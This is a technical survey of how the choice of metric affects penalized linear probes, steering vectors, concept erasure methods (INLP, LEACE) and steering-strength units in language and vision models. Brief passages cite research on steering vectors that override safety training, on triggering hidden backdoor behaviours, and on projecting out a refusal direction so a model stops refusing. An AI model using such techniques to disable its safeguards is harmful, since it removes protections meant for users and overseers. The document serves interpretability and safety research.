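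*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes that adding λI to Σ lowers its condition number and so raises the lower bound on the cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference Δμ. The paper uses this to justify studying one direction through the other. But the agreement comes from the penalty, which pulls the probe towards Δμ, so it is little evidence about the unpenalized discriminant. The bound can also remain low. If λ equals the average of the d eigenvalues of Σ, the largest eigenvalue can still be nearly dλ, and the bound is then only about 1/d.

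With fewer examples than dimensions, the discriminant direction does not exist, but w_λ exists for every positive λ. Sadeghi and Becker derive its limit as λ tends to zero for M = I. With its length rescaled, w_λ approaches the part of Δμ that is orthogonal to every within-class deviation h_i − μ_c in the training data, where μ_c is the mean of the example's class. This limiting probe gives all training examples of a class the same score, and it depends on the metric because the metric determines which directions are orthogonal. With a single example in each class, such as the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), Σ is zero and the probe points along MΔμ for every λ. That gives (2, 1) in the original coordinates and (2, 16) after the features are rescaled, the same directions as gradient descent.

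### The penalty in the two-dimensional example

For Σ = diag(4, 0.25), Δμ = (2, 1) and M = I, the family is

w_λ = (2/(4 + λ), 1/(0.25 + λ)).

The table shows the probe direction's angle from the first axis and the best accuracy it can reach on two equally frequent Gaussian classes. The last column shows the angle when a researcher scales the features by A = diag(1, 4), fits the probe, and maps it back to the original coordinates.

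| λ | w_λ with M = I | Angle | Accuracy | Angle when fitted after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 4) | 82.9° | 86.8% | 82.9° |
| 0.1 | (0.488, 2.857) | 80.3° | 86.6% | 82.9° |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 63.4° | 81.4% | 82.9° |
| 10 | (0.143, 0.098) | 34.3° | 74.6% | 82.9° |
| no limit | parallel to (2, 1) | 26.6° | 73.2% | 82.9° |

The last column is constant because A makes the within-class covariance a multiple of the identity, so the penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor. In the new coordinates, Σ' = 4I and Δμ' = (2, 4), so the probe is (2, 4)/(4 + λ). In the original coordinates, this probe is (2, 16)/(4 + λ). The penalty there adds λM^{-1} to Σ, which only rescales Σ because M^{-1} = diag(1, 1/16) is a quarter of Σ.

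In this example the penalty can only make the probe worse, because the class means and Σ are known exactly. With few examples, the estimated variances can be far too small in some directions, and a probe computed from them without a penalty puts large weights on noise. A Euclidean penalty limits those weights, but it also limits the weights on low-variance directions that do carry the concept.

### Logistic probes under a strong penalty

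For logistic regression the family is only approximate, but the limit of a strong penalty is the same. Suppose the loss is the average logistic loss plus λ w·M^{-1}w, with a free intercept. At the minimum,

2λM^{-1}w = (1/n) ∑_i y_i r_i h_i,

where r_i is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for example i. As λ grows, w shrinks to zero and the intercept alone has to match the labels, so the probe assigns every example the probability π of being positive. Then r_i is 1 − π for positive examples and π for negative ones, and the right-hand side becomes

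π(1 − π)μ₁ − (1 − π)πμ₀ = π(1 − π)Δμ,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the positive and negative class. Hence w is approximately π(1 − π)/(2λ) times MΔμ. The argument does not require the classes to overlap, to be Gaussian or to be equally frequent.

As λ tends to zero, the probe approaches the unpenalized minimizer if the classes overlap, and the maximum-margin direction in the penalty's norm if they are separable. Sadeghi and Becker mention the separable case as a caution about their own closed-form results. A penalized logistic probe on separable data therefore depends on M for every value of λ.

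### The penalty as a prior

An L2 penalty can also be interpreted as a Gaussian prior on w. If the prior has mean zero and covariance S, the negative log posterior is the summed logistic loss plus ½ w·S^{-1}w, up to a constant. Minimizing the average loss over n examples plus λ w·M^{-1}w therefore gives the most probable w under a prior with covariance M/(2nλ). If λ stays fixed as n grows, the prior becomes narrower, so keeping the same prior requires scaling λ as 1/n.

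A displacement v changes the log-odds by w·v. Under the prior, this change has standard deviation √(v·Mv/(2nλ)), which is proportional to the length of v in the metric M. A researcher who chooses M = I therefore expects all displacements of a given Euclidean length to affect the concept's log-odds about equally, while one who chooses M = Σ^{-1} expects this of all displacements of one within-class standard deviation.

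These assumptions differ greatly when variances differ widely. Variances in Emneby and colleagues' small transformer span eight orders of magnitude, so the Euclidean prior implies that the expected change in log-odds from a step of one standard deviation is at least 10,000 times as large along the widest direction as along the narrowest. That may be sensible if a model represents important concepts with large variance, but it is a poor assumption for a concept that the model represents in a low-variance direction, even if it does so reliably.

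### Preprocessing as a choice of metric

Researchers often preprocess activations before fitting a probe, and each linear step changes the metric of the penalty. Centering, which subtracts the mean activation, is a pure shift, so with a free intercept the penalized fit keeps the same w. This fails if the probe has no intercept. Under a strong penalty such a probe assigns every example a probability of one half, and w tends to a multiple of

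M(½Δμ + (π − ½)(μ₁ + μ₀)).

When the classes differ in size, the second term is a multiple of the sum of the class means. If the activations share a large common component, the probe may point mostly along that component unless the researcher centers the data first.

Standardization divides each feature by its standard deviation s_j, so M is diagonal with entries 1/s_j². Practitioners usually compute s_j over both classes together. In the example with equally frequent classes, the overall variances are 5 and 0.5, because the difference between the class means adds to the within-class variances of 4 and 0.25.

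Whitening by the within-class covariance sets M = Σ^{-1}, so w_λ is a multiple of Σ^{-1}Δμ for every λ. Whitening by the overall covariance Σ_T gives the same direction, because Σ_T differs from Σ only by a multiple of ΔμΔμ^T. The next table compares the probes after converting them back to the original coordinates. In the table, λ = 1 always refers to the coordinates used for fitting.

| Preprocessing | M, up to scale | Angle at λ = 1 | Angle as λ grows without limit |
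|---|---|---|---|
| None, or centering with a free intercept | diag(1, 1) | 63.4° | 26.6° |
| Dividing by overall standard deviations | diag(1, 10) | 80.5° | 78.7° |
| Whitening, within-class or overall | Σ^{-1} or Σ_T^{-1} | 82.9° | 82.9° |

Standardization does nearly as well as whitening here because the two features are uncorrelated within each class, but unlike whitening, its effect depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the example by 45 degrees, both features have a within-class variance of 2.125, and their within-class correlation is 0.88. Dividing them by their within-class standard deviations then scales both by the same factor, so the penalty can still turn the probe through the full 56 degrees.

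Whitening also removes one reason to use an L2 penalty, which is to protect the probe from badly estimated variances. Once the covariance is a multiple of the identity, the penalty shortens the probe without changing its direction. In high dimensions, where many estimated variances are unreliable, favoring high-variance directions may be worth making the probe depend on the coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker's training sets had fewer examples than dimensions, and their probes performed best at an intermediate λ, which suggests that the Euclidean penalty helped.

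Some researchers project activations onto their leading principal components before fitting. In the eigenvector formula (with overall variances in place of within-class ones), this replaces the smooth factor e_k/(e_k + λ) with 1 for the directions kept and 0 for those discarded. Ranking directions by variance uses the Euclidean metric, so the result depends on coordinates even if the later fit has no penalty. Yao and colleagues describe the same problem in SVCCA, a method that compares two networks. Its first stage discards low-variance directions, which makes the result depend on coordinates. Its second stage is unaffected by invertible linear maps but cannot remove that dependence.

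Scaling each activation to unit length, h/||h||, is nonlinear because it divides each activation by its own length. It sends (2, 1) and (4, 2) to the same point, so no single A describes it and no M reproduces its effect on the penalty. It also requires its own choice of metric to define length. If all activations have nearly the same length, it is close to a uniform rescaling. Otherwise, it discards any information in the lengths, and a small displacement has a larger effect on a short activation than on a long one.

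### The units of λ

Multiplying every activation by c corresponds to M = c²I, so the penalty term λM^{-1} becomes (λ/c²)I. Multiplying λ by c² then restores the original probe. Choosing λ by validation therefore compensates for a uniform rescaling, as long as the search covers the right range. This is still true if the rescaling is combined with a rotation or reflection, because M is still c²I.

In general, no choice of λ can compensate for any other linear map, because the two families of probes then have different endpoints, Δμ and MΔμ. In the example, tuning λ in the original coordinates can give any angle between 26.6 and 82.9 degrees, but tuning it after the rescaling always gives 82.9 degrees.

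Uniform rescaling matters when researchers compare values of λ across models. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average within-class variance per dimension, τ = tr(Σ)/d, is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4000 and 7000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 100τ in the LLaMA model, which is strong enough to move the probe direction far towards the mean difference, but less than a thousandth of τ in the Gemma model.

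They therefore report λ in units of τ. Their family of probes is a case of Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis, which replaces Σ with the mixture (1 − γ)Σ + γτI, where γ = λ/(λ + τ). At λ = τ, the mixture gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and a spherical covariance with the same total variance. They compute the probes in closed form at 13 values of λ/τ from 10^{-3} to 10^3, spaced half a decade apart, and add the mean difference as an endpoint. In all three models, detection was best near λ = τ even though the raw values of λ differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, which is good evidence for τ as a unit. But τ corrects only for overall scale. A covariance with equal variance in every direction can have the same τ as one with nearly all its variance in a few directions.

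Library defaults fix λ in raw units. The logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, minimizes

½||w||² + C ∑_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))),

with C = 1 unless the researcher changes it, and does not standardize the features. Dividing by Cn shows that this is the average loss with λ = 1/(2Cn), so the default penalty weakens relative to the average loss as the dataset grows. To compare it with the ridge family, expand the loss around w = 0 for balanced classes. The minimizer of this approximation satisfies

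(Σ_T + 8λI)w = Δμ,

so C corresponds to a ridge penalty of 8λ = 4/(Cn).

With 1,000 examples and C = 1, the equivalent ridge penalty is 0.004. By this rough conversion, the default is 0.4τ in the LLaMA model, close to Sadeghi and Becker's best value, and about a millionth of τ in the Gemma model. The conversion becomes inaccurate once a probe classifies most examples confidently, because the logistic loss then curves much less. On separable data with such a weak penalty, the probe is closer to the maximum-margin direction than to any ridge solution. Two researchers who both report "logistic regression with default settings" may therefore have trained quite different kinds of probe.

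Validation with a standard grid does not always solve this. The cross-validated version in scikit-learn tries ten values of C from 10^{-4} to 10^4. With 1,000 examples, its strongest penalty converts to 40, which is 4000τ for the LLaMA model but at most 0.01τ for the Gemma model. Unit-length scaling has the opposite effect. The variances of unit-length activations add up to at most 1, so with d = 4096 their average is at most 0.00024. The default penalty of 0.004 is then at least 16 times this average, which moves the probe direction well towards the mean difference.

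Sadeghi and Becker also use an L2 penalty to fit the affine maps that carry directions between models, on 12,800 neutral texts, with the penalty strength α chosen on 3,200 others. They minimize the summed squared error plus α||B||², where B is the matrix of the map from source activations h_S to target activations h_T and ||B||² is the sum of its squared entries. The solution is

B = cov(h_T, h_S)(Σ_S + (α/n)I)^{-1},

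where Σ_S is the covariance of the source activations. A linear change of the target's coordinates just multiplies B by the matrix of that change, so the fit depends on the metric of the source alone.

Transferring a probe from model 1 to model 2 through the fitted reverse map gives the same weights as a ridge regression that predicts the probe's model 1 scores from model 2's activations. The transferred probe is therefore a penalized probe, and its weights shrink along directions in which model 2's activations vary little on neutral text.

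### Feature scaling and concept vectors in vision models

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examine feature scaling in image classifiers. They study concept activation vectors, which represent a concept, such as a timestamp printed on an image, as a direction in a layer's activations. Researchers usually train a linear classifier to detect the concept, most often a support vector machine with an L2 penalty, and use its weights as the vector. Pahde and colleagues call this vector a filter and propose an alternative, the "pattern", which is the covariance between activations and labels divided by the variance of the labels. For two classes, this is the mean difference.

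They prove that multiplying one feature by γ divides its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression by γ, in line with the rule w' = A^{-T}w. They also show in the appendix that the pattern's entry for that feature is multiplied by γ, as it should be for a displacement, but in the main text they call the pattern "invariant under feature scaling".

Pahde and colleagues treat the inverse scaling as a defect because it turns the filter away from the concept direction unless the filter is exactly parallel or orthogonal to the scaled axis. In their demonstration, the signal lies along the first axis, the noise is equal in all directions, and they multiply the first feature by 1000. With unlimited data, the discriminant direction would still lie along the first axis. But suppose sampling noise makes the fitted weights (1, 0.05) before the scaling. After the scaling, they are (0.001, 0.05), almost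 at right angles to the signal, but the filter still gives every image the same score as before.

Inverse scaling is thus correct for a detector, and a weight that grew with γ would count the scaled feature γ² times too heavily. Inverse scaling causes trouble only when a researcher uses the weights as a displacement, as in TCAV, which measures how sensitive a classifier's output is to a concept by multiplying a concept vector by the output's gradient. The gradient is a functional, so the result is independent of the coordinates only if the concept vector is a displacement. The criticism therefore applies to using filters in TCAV, but not to the filters themselves.

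Their theorem on correlated noise has a similar explanation. They prove that when noise affects both features together, the weights with the least variance tilt away from the signal direction by an amount that depends on the noise. The tilt improves detection because the tilted direction is the discriminant direction for their noise covariance.

Pahde and colleagues suggest normalizing features to address the scaling problem. They compared centering, scaling each feature by its maximum, and both together, on the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained on skin-lesion images or hand X-rays. Feature scaling brought filters closer to the true concept direction, but the pattern was still closer than the filters under every kind of preprocessing. Scaling has a similar effect in the two-dimensional example. Standardizing the features by their overall standard deviations before adding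 the discriminant weights to an activation reduces the angle between the resulting displacement and the mean difference from 56 degrees to 12, measured in the original coordinates.

Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and three datasets with artificially controlled concepts, patterns aligned better with the true direction, while filters better separated images with and without the concept. The alignment result follows partly from defining the true direction as the change in activation when the concept is added to or removed from an image, and comparing it with each vector by Euclidean cosine. The mean difference estimates this kind of change, so it has an advantage that a good detector lacks. Separability depends only on scores, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates.

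Pahde and colleagues found stronger evidence for patterns when they fine-tuned classifiers to ignore the concept, by penalizing the squared product of the gradient and the concept vector. In the skin-lesion dataset, they had added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images so that classifiers would learn to rely on it. On test images that all carried the timestamp, VGG16 was 28% accurate before correction, 30% to 37% after correction with different filters, and 69% after correction with the pattern. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%. The advantage varied between models. A ResNet-18 trained on the X-rays reached 74% with a logistic filter and 67% with the pattern. Correcting the skin-lesion ResNet-18 with the pattern cut its accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that filters may be better for deciding whether an image contains the concept.

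## Directions found or removed under a norm constraint

An L2 penalty limits the length of a probe's weights. Other methods limit the length of a change to the activations. Researchers search for the steering vector of a given length that changes a model's output most, or for the smallest edit that changes a probe's score. They usually measure length with the Euclidean norm, so the direction they find depends on the coordinates. Removing a concept from the activations can also depend on the coordinates, but the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear probe is the same for every inner product.

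### Two constrained problems

Suppose a researcher wants to raise one output of a model, such as the logit of a token (the score from which the model computes the token's probability). For a small displacement v, the output changes by about g·v, where g is its gradient with respect to the activation. Longer displacements always do more in this approximation, so the problem needs a limit:

maximize g·v subject to v·Mv ≤ r².

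Since g·v = (M^{-1}g)·Mv, it is the inner product of M^{-1}g and v under M, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g·v ≤ r√(g·M^{-1}g).

Equality holds only when v is the positive multiple of M^{-1}g with length r. A second problem fixes the effect, here on a probe's score, and minimizes the length:

minimize v·Mv subject to w·v = c.

The same inequality, with w in place of g, shows that the length is at least |c|/√(w·M^{-1}w). The only displacement that attains this bound is

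v = cM^{-1}w/(w·M^{-1}w).

In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant probe is w = (0.5, 4), and adding the mean difference Δμ = (2, 1) raises its score by 5. The table compares the smallest displacements that also raise the score by 5 under two inner products.

| | Smallest under M = I | Smallest under M = diag(1, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | (0.154, 1.231) | (2, 1) |
| Length under M = I | 1.24 | 2.24 |
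| Length under M = diag(1, 16) | 4.93 | 4.47 |
| Change in each feature, in within-class standard deviations | 0.08 and 2.46 | 1 and 2 |

With M = diag(1, 16), the solution is exactly Δμ. The Euclidean solution gets nearly all of its effect from the second feature. When added to the mean of the negative class, it overshoots the positive mean on the second feature and barely changes the first. Park and colleagues pose steering as the same minimization, but replace the norm with the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit.

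### From classifier weights to activation patterns

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) draws the distinction between filters and patterns that Pahde and colleagues later used. A pattern gives the strength of a brain signal in each recording channel. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the other records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second weight is as large as the first even though that channel contains no brain signal, so a surgeon who read large weights as a map of brain function could operate in the wrong place.

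Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data converts it into a pattern. In a Gaussian example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the within-class covariance has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The discriminant direction is (1, 2). The second channel's correlation with the label is only 0.04, but it gets twice the weight of the first because it helps cancel the first channel's noise. Multiplying (1, 2) by this covariance gives (0.42, 0), which is parallel to the mean difference.

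To see why, note that the covariance between the activation h and the score w·h is Σ_T w, where Σ_T = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμ^T is again the covariance of all activations and π the fraction of positive examples. For the discriminant w = Σ^{-1}Δμ,

Σ_T w = Δμ + π(1 − π)(w·Δμ)Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)w·Δμ)Δμ.

The within-class part of the covariance cancels the inverse in w, and the between-class part contains only variation along Δμ.

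Dividing Σ_T w by the variance of the score, w·Σ_T w, gives the solution of the second constrained problem with c = 1 and M = Σ_T^{-1}. The rescaled pattern is therefore the shortest displacement that raises the score by one unit, when length is measured in standard deviations of the data. In the example, it is Δμ/5. Computing it does not require the full covariance matrix. PennLINC's *haufe transforms*, a guide for neuroimaging researchers, describes the calculation as taking the covariance between each feature and the model's predictions.

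The discriminant's pattern is parallel to Δμ, but not every probe's is. With a Euclidean ridge penalty of λ = 1, the probe in the example is (0.4, 0.8) and its pattern is (2.4, 0.6), which lies 14 degrees from the first axis, compared with 26.6 degrees for Δμ. Multiplying by the covariance does not restore the weight that the penalty removed from the low-variance feature, so the pattern of a penalized probe still depends on the coordinates used to fit the probe. Using the labels in place of the predictions, as Pahde and colleagues do, avoids this dependence because the covariance between activations and labels is always a multiple of Δμ.

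### Searches at a fixed norm

Scaling a gradient g to unit length and adding it to an activation solves the first constrained problem with M = I. This displacement gives the largest first-order change in the output of any with unit Euclidean length. Like probe weights, the gradient is a functional, so adding it in different coordinates pushes the model in different directions. Comparing steering vectors at equal Euclidean length also relies on the choice M = I.

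*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses gradients to remove a protected attribute, such as gender, from a model's representations. The method trains a nonlinear classifier to predict the attribute and then moves each activation by

−f(h)∇f/||∇f||²,

where f is the classifier's log-odds and ∇f is its gradient at h. This is the second constrained problem with M = I and c = −f(h): the smallest Euclidean displacement that brings a linear approximation of the classifier to even odds. If the classifier is itself linear, the step projects the activation orthogonally onto the decision boundary.

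Mack and Turner (2024) search for steering vectors without specifying a behaviour in advance in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. They add a vector of fixed Euclidean length at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Using a single prompt, they found vectors that override a model's safety training and others that trigger hidden backdoor behaviours.

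This search depends on two inner products, one at each layer. For a small displacement v, the later activations change by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to the earlier ones. If N is the inner product at the later layer, the search maximizes Jv·NJv at a fixed value of v·Mv. The solution satisfies

J^T NJv = μMv

for the largest possible μ. With M = N = I, it is the singular vector of J with the largest singular value. Rescaling the features of either layer can change the answer, whereas the gradient of a single logit depends only on the metric at the layer where the researcher intervenes.

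At a larger radius, the network's response is no longer linear, so the best direction also depends on the radius. Changing coordinates then changes which displacements the search considers. For example, after the rescaling A = diag(1, 4), the circle of radius 1 corresponds to the ellipse p² + 16q² = 1 in the original coordinates. The search can still change the first feature by up to 1, but it can change the second by at most 0.25.

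Mack and Turner report that random vectors of the same length usually just rephrase the normal output, so length alone does not explain their results. On one prompt, Mack also tried the leading eigenvectors of the objective's second derivatives at v = 0, which solve the problem for small displacements, and found nothing interesting at any length. This suggests that the useful vectors depend on the nonlinear response at a finite radius, where the choice of norm could matter considerably. Whitening the activations before the search would instead limit each displacement in standard deviations of the data.

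Other searches target a specific output. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes steering vectors trained on one example to raise or lower the probability of a given text. This objective needs no inner product at a later layer, but limiting the vector's length requires one at the layer where the vector is added. Even without a limit, ordinary gradient ascent uses the Euclidean metric, as gradient descent does when training a probe. If many vectors make the target text almost certain, the choice of coordinates can therefore affect which one training reaches.

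### Principal components of activation differences

Some steering methods use a principal component of differences in activation. Sadeghi and Becker cite Zou and colleagues' representation engineering as an example. Given differences d_1, …, d_n, let C be the average of the matrices d_i d_i^T. The leading component is the vector u that maximizes u·Cu, the average squared score u·d_i, subject to ||u|| = 1. If a researcher computes it after a coordinate change A and carries it back as a displacement v, then v satisfies

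CMv = μv, where M = A^T A,

for the largest μ. The direction generally depends on M. It does not if all the differences are parallel, because their common direction then solves the equation for every M.

In the two-dimensional example, the differences between independent positive and negative examples have mean Δμ and covariance 2Σ, so C has rows (12, 2) and (2, 1.5), and its leading component lies 10.4 degrees from the first axis. After rescaling by A = diag(1, 4), the leading component is (2, 4). Undoing the rescaling turns this into Δμ, which lies 26.6 degrees from the first axis. Rescaling the second feature by other factors, then undoing it, can give any angle between 9.5 and 36.9 degrees.

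Standard PCA software first subtracts the average difference, which removes the contribution of Δμ from C. In the original coordinates, the leading component is then (1, 0), whatever the class means are. After the rescaling, all directions have equal variance. Reversing the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs avoids this problem, because the differences then average to about zero.

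The component (2, 4) found after the rescaling corresponds to the discriminant direction, not to Δμ, when a researcher uses it to classify rather than to steer. The mean of the differences needs no inner product, so it is the safer choice for a displacement that should not depend on the coordinates.

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction from an activation, a researcher needs a functional w, which determines how much to subtract, and a displacement v, which determines what to subtract:

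h → h − v(w·h)/(w·v).

Afterwards, w gives every activation a score of zero. The map is the same in all coordinate systems if v transforms as a displacement and w as a functional. An orthogonal projection uses one array for both roles:

h → h − w(w·h)/(w·w).

Projecting out a direction uses the same array to compute how much to subtract and as the vector to subtract. This treats a probe, which is a functional, as a displacement, and a mean difference, which is a displacement, as a functional. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and colleagues, who add a mean difference Δμ to make a model refuse requests and project it out to prevent refusals. Adding Δμ needs no inner product, but projecting it out does, because the amount to subtract from an activation h is proportional to Δμ·h.

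In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel et al. (2020) remove a concept with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier for the concept, project the data orthogonally onto the subspace where the classifier's weights give a score of zero, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. On word embeddings, 35 rounds with an L2-regularized support vector machine reduced its accuracy at classifying words as male-biased or female-biased from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, as they expected, because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

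"Null It Out", which introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), calls orthogonal projection the "least harming" way to remove the information that one classifier uses, because it moves each activation to the nearest point in the classifier's nullspace. This is true for Euclidean distance. For another inner product M, reaching the nearest point requires subtracting a multiple of M^{-1}w, where w is the classifier's weight vector. The L2 penalty also affects which w the classifier finds, so INLP uses the Euclidean metric twice in each round, once to fit the classifier and once to project.

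In the two-dimensional example, projecting out the discriminant w = (0.5, 4) leaves class means that differ by (1.846, −0.231). A new probe can still classify 68% of examples correctly, down from 86.8%, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension. After rescaling by A, the discriminant is parallel to the mean difference, and one round removes the concept completely.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant prediction, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean. INLP's first round does not meet this condition. For two classes, an affine map h → Ph + b makes the means equal if and only if PΔμ = 0. A map that removes one direction must therefore subtract multiples of Δμ, but any linear functional w with w·Δμ ≠ 0 can determine the multiple for each h.

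Mean projection meets this condition by using Δμ as both v and w. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection removes gender information from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changes the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations.

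### Why LEACE does not depend on the norm

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also subtracts multiples of Δμ, but chooses w to keep the average edit small. To keep the mean activation μ fixed, it measures scores from μ. If we scale w so that w·Δμ = 1, the edit to an activation is −(w·(h − μ))Δμ, and its average squared length is

(w·Σ_T w)(Δμ·MΔμ).

The inner product M appears only in the second factor, which does not contain w, so the same w is best for every M. This w minimizes the variance of the score, w·Σ_T w, subject to w·Δμ = 1. That is the second constrained problem with Σ_T as the metric, and its solution is a multiple of Σ_T^{-1}Δμ, the discriminant direction. LEACE therefore subtracts a multiple of the mean difference, and the discriminant determines the multiple.

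Belrose and colleagues prove this for all affine maps, including those that subtract more than one displacement. In perpendicular axes where M is diagonal, the average squared edit is a sum of one term per row of P, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of M. The condition PΔμ = 0 also gives a separate equation for each row, so we can optimize each row on its own, and multiplying its term by a positive number does not change the optimum.

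The same argument covers some stricter requirements. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, a later method that erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a separate task label. Preserving this covariance also gives each row of P its own equation, so the smallest edit that meets both requirements is again the same for every M.

The next table compares the methods on the two-dimensional example, with all scores measured from the mean activation and INLP using the unpenalized discriminant.

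| Method | Displacement v | Functional w | Average squared edit, M = I | Average squared edit, M = diag(1, 16) | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | 0.69 | 10.9 | 68% |
| INLP, two rounds | all directions | all directions | 5.5 | 13 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4.5 | 18 | 50% |
| LEACE | (2, 1) | (0.5, 4) | 2.25 | 9 | 50% |

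Of the three methods that erase the concept, LEACE makes the smallest edit under both inner products. Mean projection makes an edit twice as large in both columns because it subtracts less suitable multiples of the same displacement. Under M = diag(1, 16), it changes the activations more than deleting everything does, because it adds variation from the first feature to the second. LEACE and one round of INLP move the activations onto the same line, on which the discriminant score is constant. INLP moves each activation to the nearest point on that line but leaves the class means apart.

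*LEACE* claims in its abstract that its edit is minimal for "a broad class of norms". The theorem covers every norm that comes from an inner product, but not others such as the L1 norm. The edit is minimal in average squared size, so some activations may move further than they would under another method. A researcher who knows each example's label when editing can make an even smaller edit by shifting both class means to the overall mean. This edit is also optimal for every M, and its average squared Euclidean length in the example is 1.25.

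The solution is unique only in directions where the training activations vary. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse, which makes the result depend on the Euclidean metric again for new activations outside the span of the training data. Belrose and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their language-model experiments by fitting LEACE on about 4.2 million tokens.

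They also show that the choice of eraser can change conclusions about a model. To test where the language model BERT relies on parts of speech, they erased that information from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions without fully hiding the information, and had the largest effect on the model's predictions at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP deletes so many dimensions that its effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech alone.

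In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal projection that reduces to mean projection for two classes. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension left the loss at 0.69. They conclude that they would have overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech if they had used only SAL. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so the type of projection may not explain the entire gap between the two methods.

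LEACE can make an activation longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, an activation at (0, 1) relative to the mean moves to (−1.6, 0.2). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation failed. To prevent this, they mix the LEACE map with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance of the activations. Total variance is a Euclidean quantity, so the edit again depends on the coordinates wherever this correction applies.

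## What a steering strength measures

After choosing a steering vector v, researchers must still decide how far to move the activations along it, and they measure this steering strength α in different units. A strength of 2 can move an activation by twice the mean difference, by a Euclidean length of 2, or by twice the activation's own length. The mean difference is the only common unit that doesn't require an inner product. Using the others can change which of two steering vectors looks stronger.

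### Six units of strength

The table lists six conventions. In it, u is the steering vector scaled to unit length, and r is the length of the activation h. The last two columns show one unit of steering strength as a multiple of the mean difference Δμ = (2, 1) in the two-dimensional example, before and after the rescaling A = diag(1, 4). These values use v = Δμ, h = (3, 4) and, for the shared norm, a second steering vector (3, 0).

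| One unit of strength | Steered activation | Coordinate changes that preserve it | Original | After A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean difference | h + αv | All invertible linear maps, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean length 1 | h + αu | Rotations, reflections, shifts | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Average length m of several steering vectors | h + αmu | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, shifts | 1.17 | 0.84 |
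| Length r of the activation | h + αru | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | 2.24 | 3.64 |
| One standard deviation σ along u | h + ασu | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, shifts | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| One degree | h turned towards v by α | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | not a multiple | not a multiple |

A raw mean difference takes its length from the data, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) deliberately leave their steering vectors at this length in *Steering Awareness*. The strength then doesn't show how far apart the class means are or how strongly the model responds to the gap. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steers Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, with mean differences between emotional and neutral scenes. Adding half the mean difference for fear raised the share of validation images that the model labelled as fearful from 5.4% to 12.9%, while adding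 half the mean difference for sadness made it label nearly every image as sad.

Scaling v to unit length removes the influence of the gap, but a length of 1 has no fixed relation to the scale of the model's activations. Given the within-class variances Sadeghi and Becker report, a displacement of length 1 in a direction of average variance is ten standard deviations in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation in Gemma-3-12B-it.

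Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescales the steering vectors for seven behaviours at one layer to their average length, m, so that the behaviours can be compared. This hides differences in length between the vectors, and the unit of steering strength depends on which other behaviours the study includes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, use the length of the layer's mean activation instead. That length depends on the origin, so it would be zero if they first subtracted the mean from every activation.

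Some researchers scale the displacement to the activation it modifies. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) multiply a unit vector v by a fraction of each token's activation norm, so tokens with longer activations receive a larger push. They obtain v by projecting a mean difference orthogonally onto a subspace, which shortens it, and then normalizing the result. The strength therefore does not indicate how much of the mean difference the projection removed.

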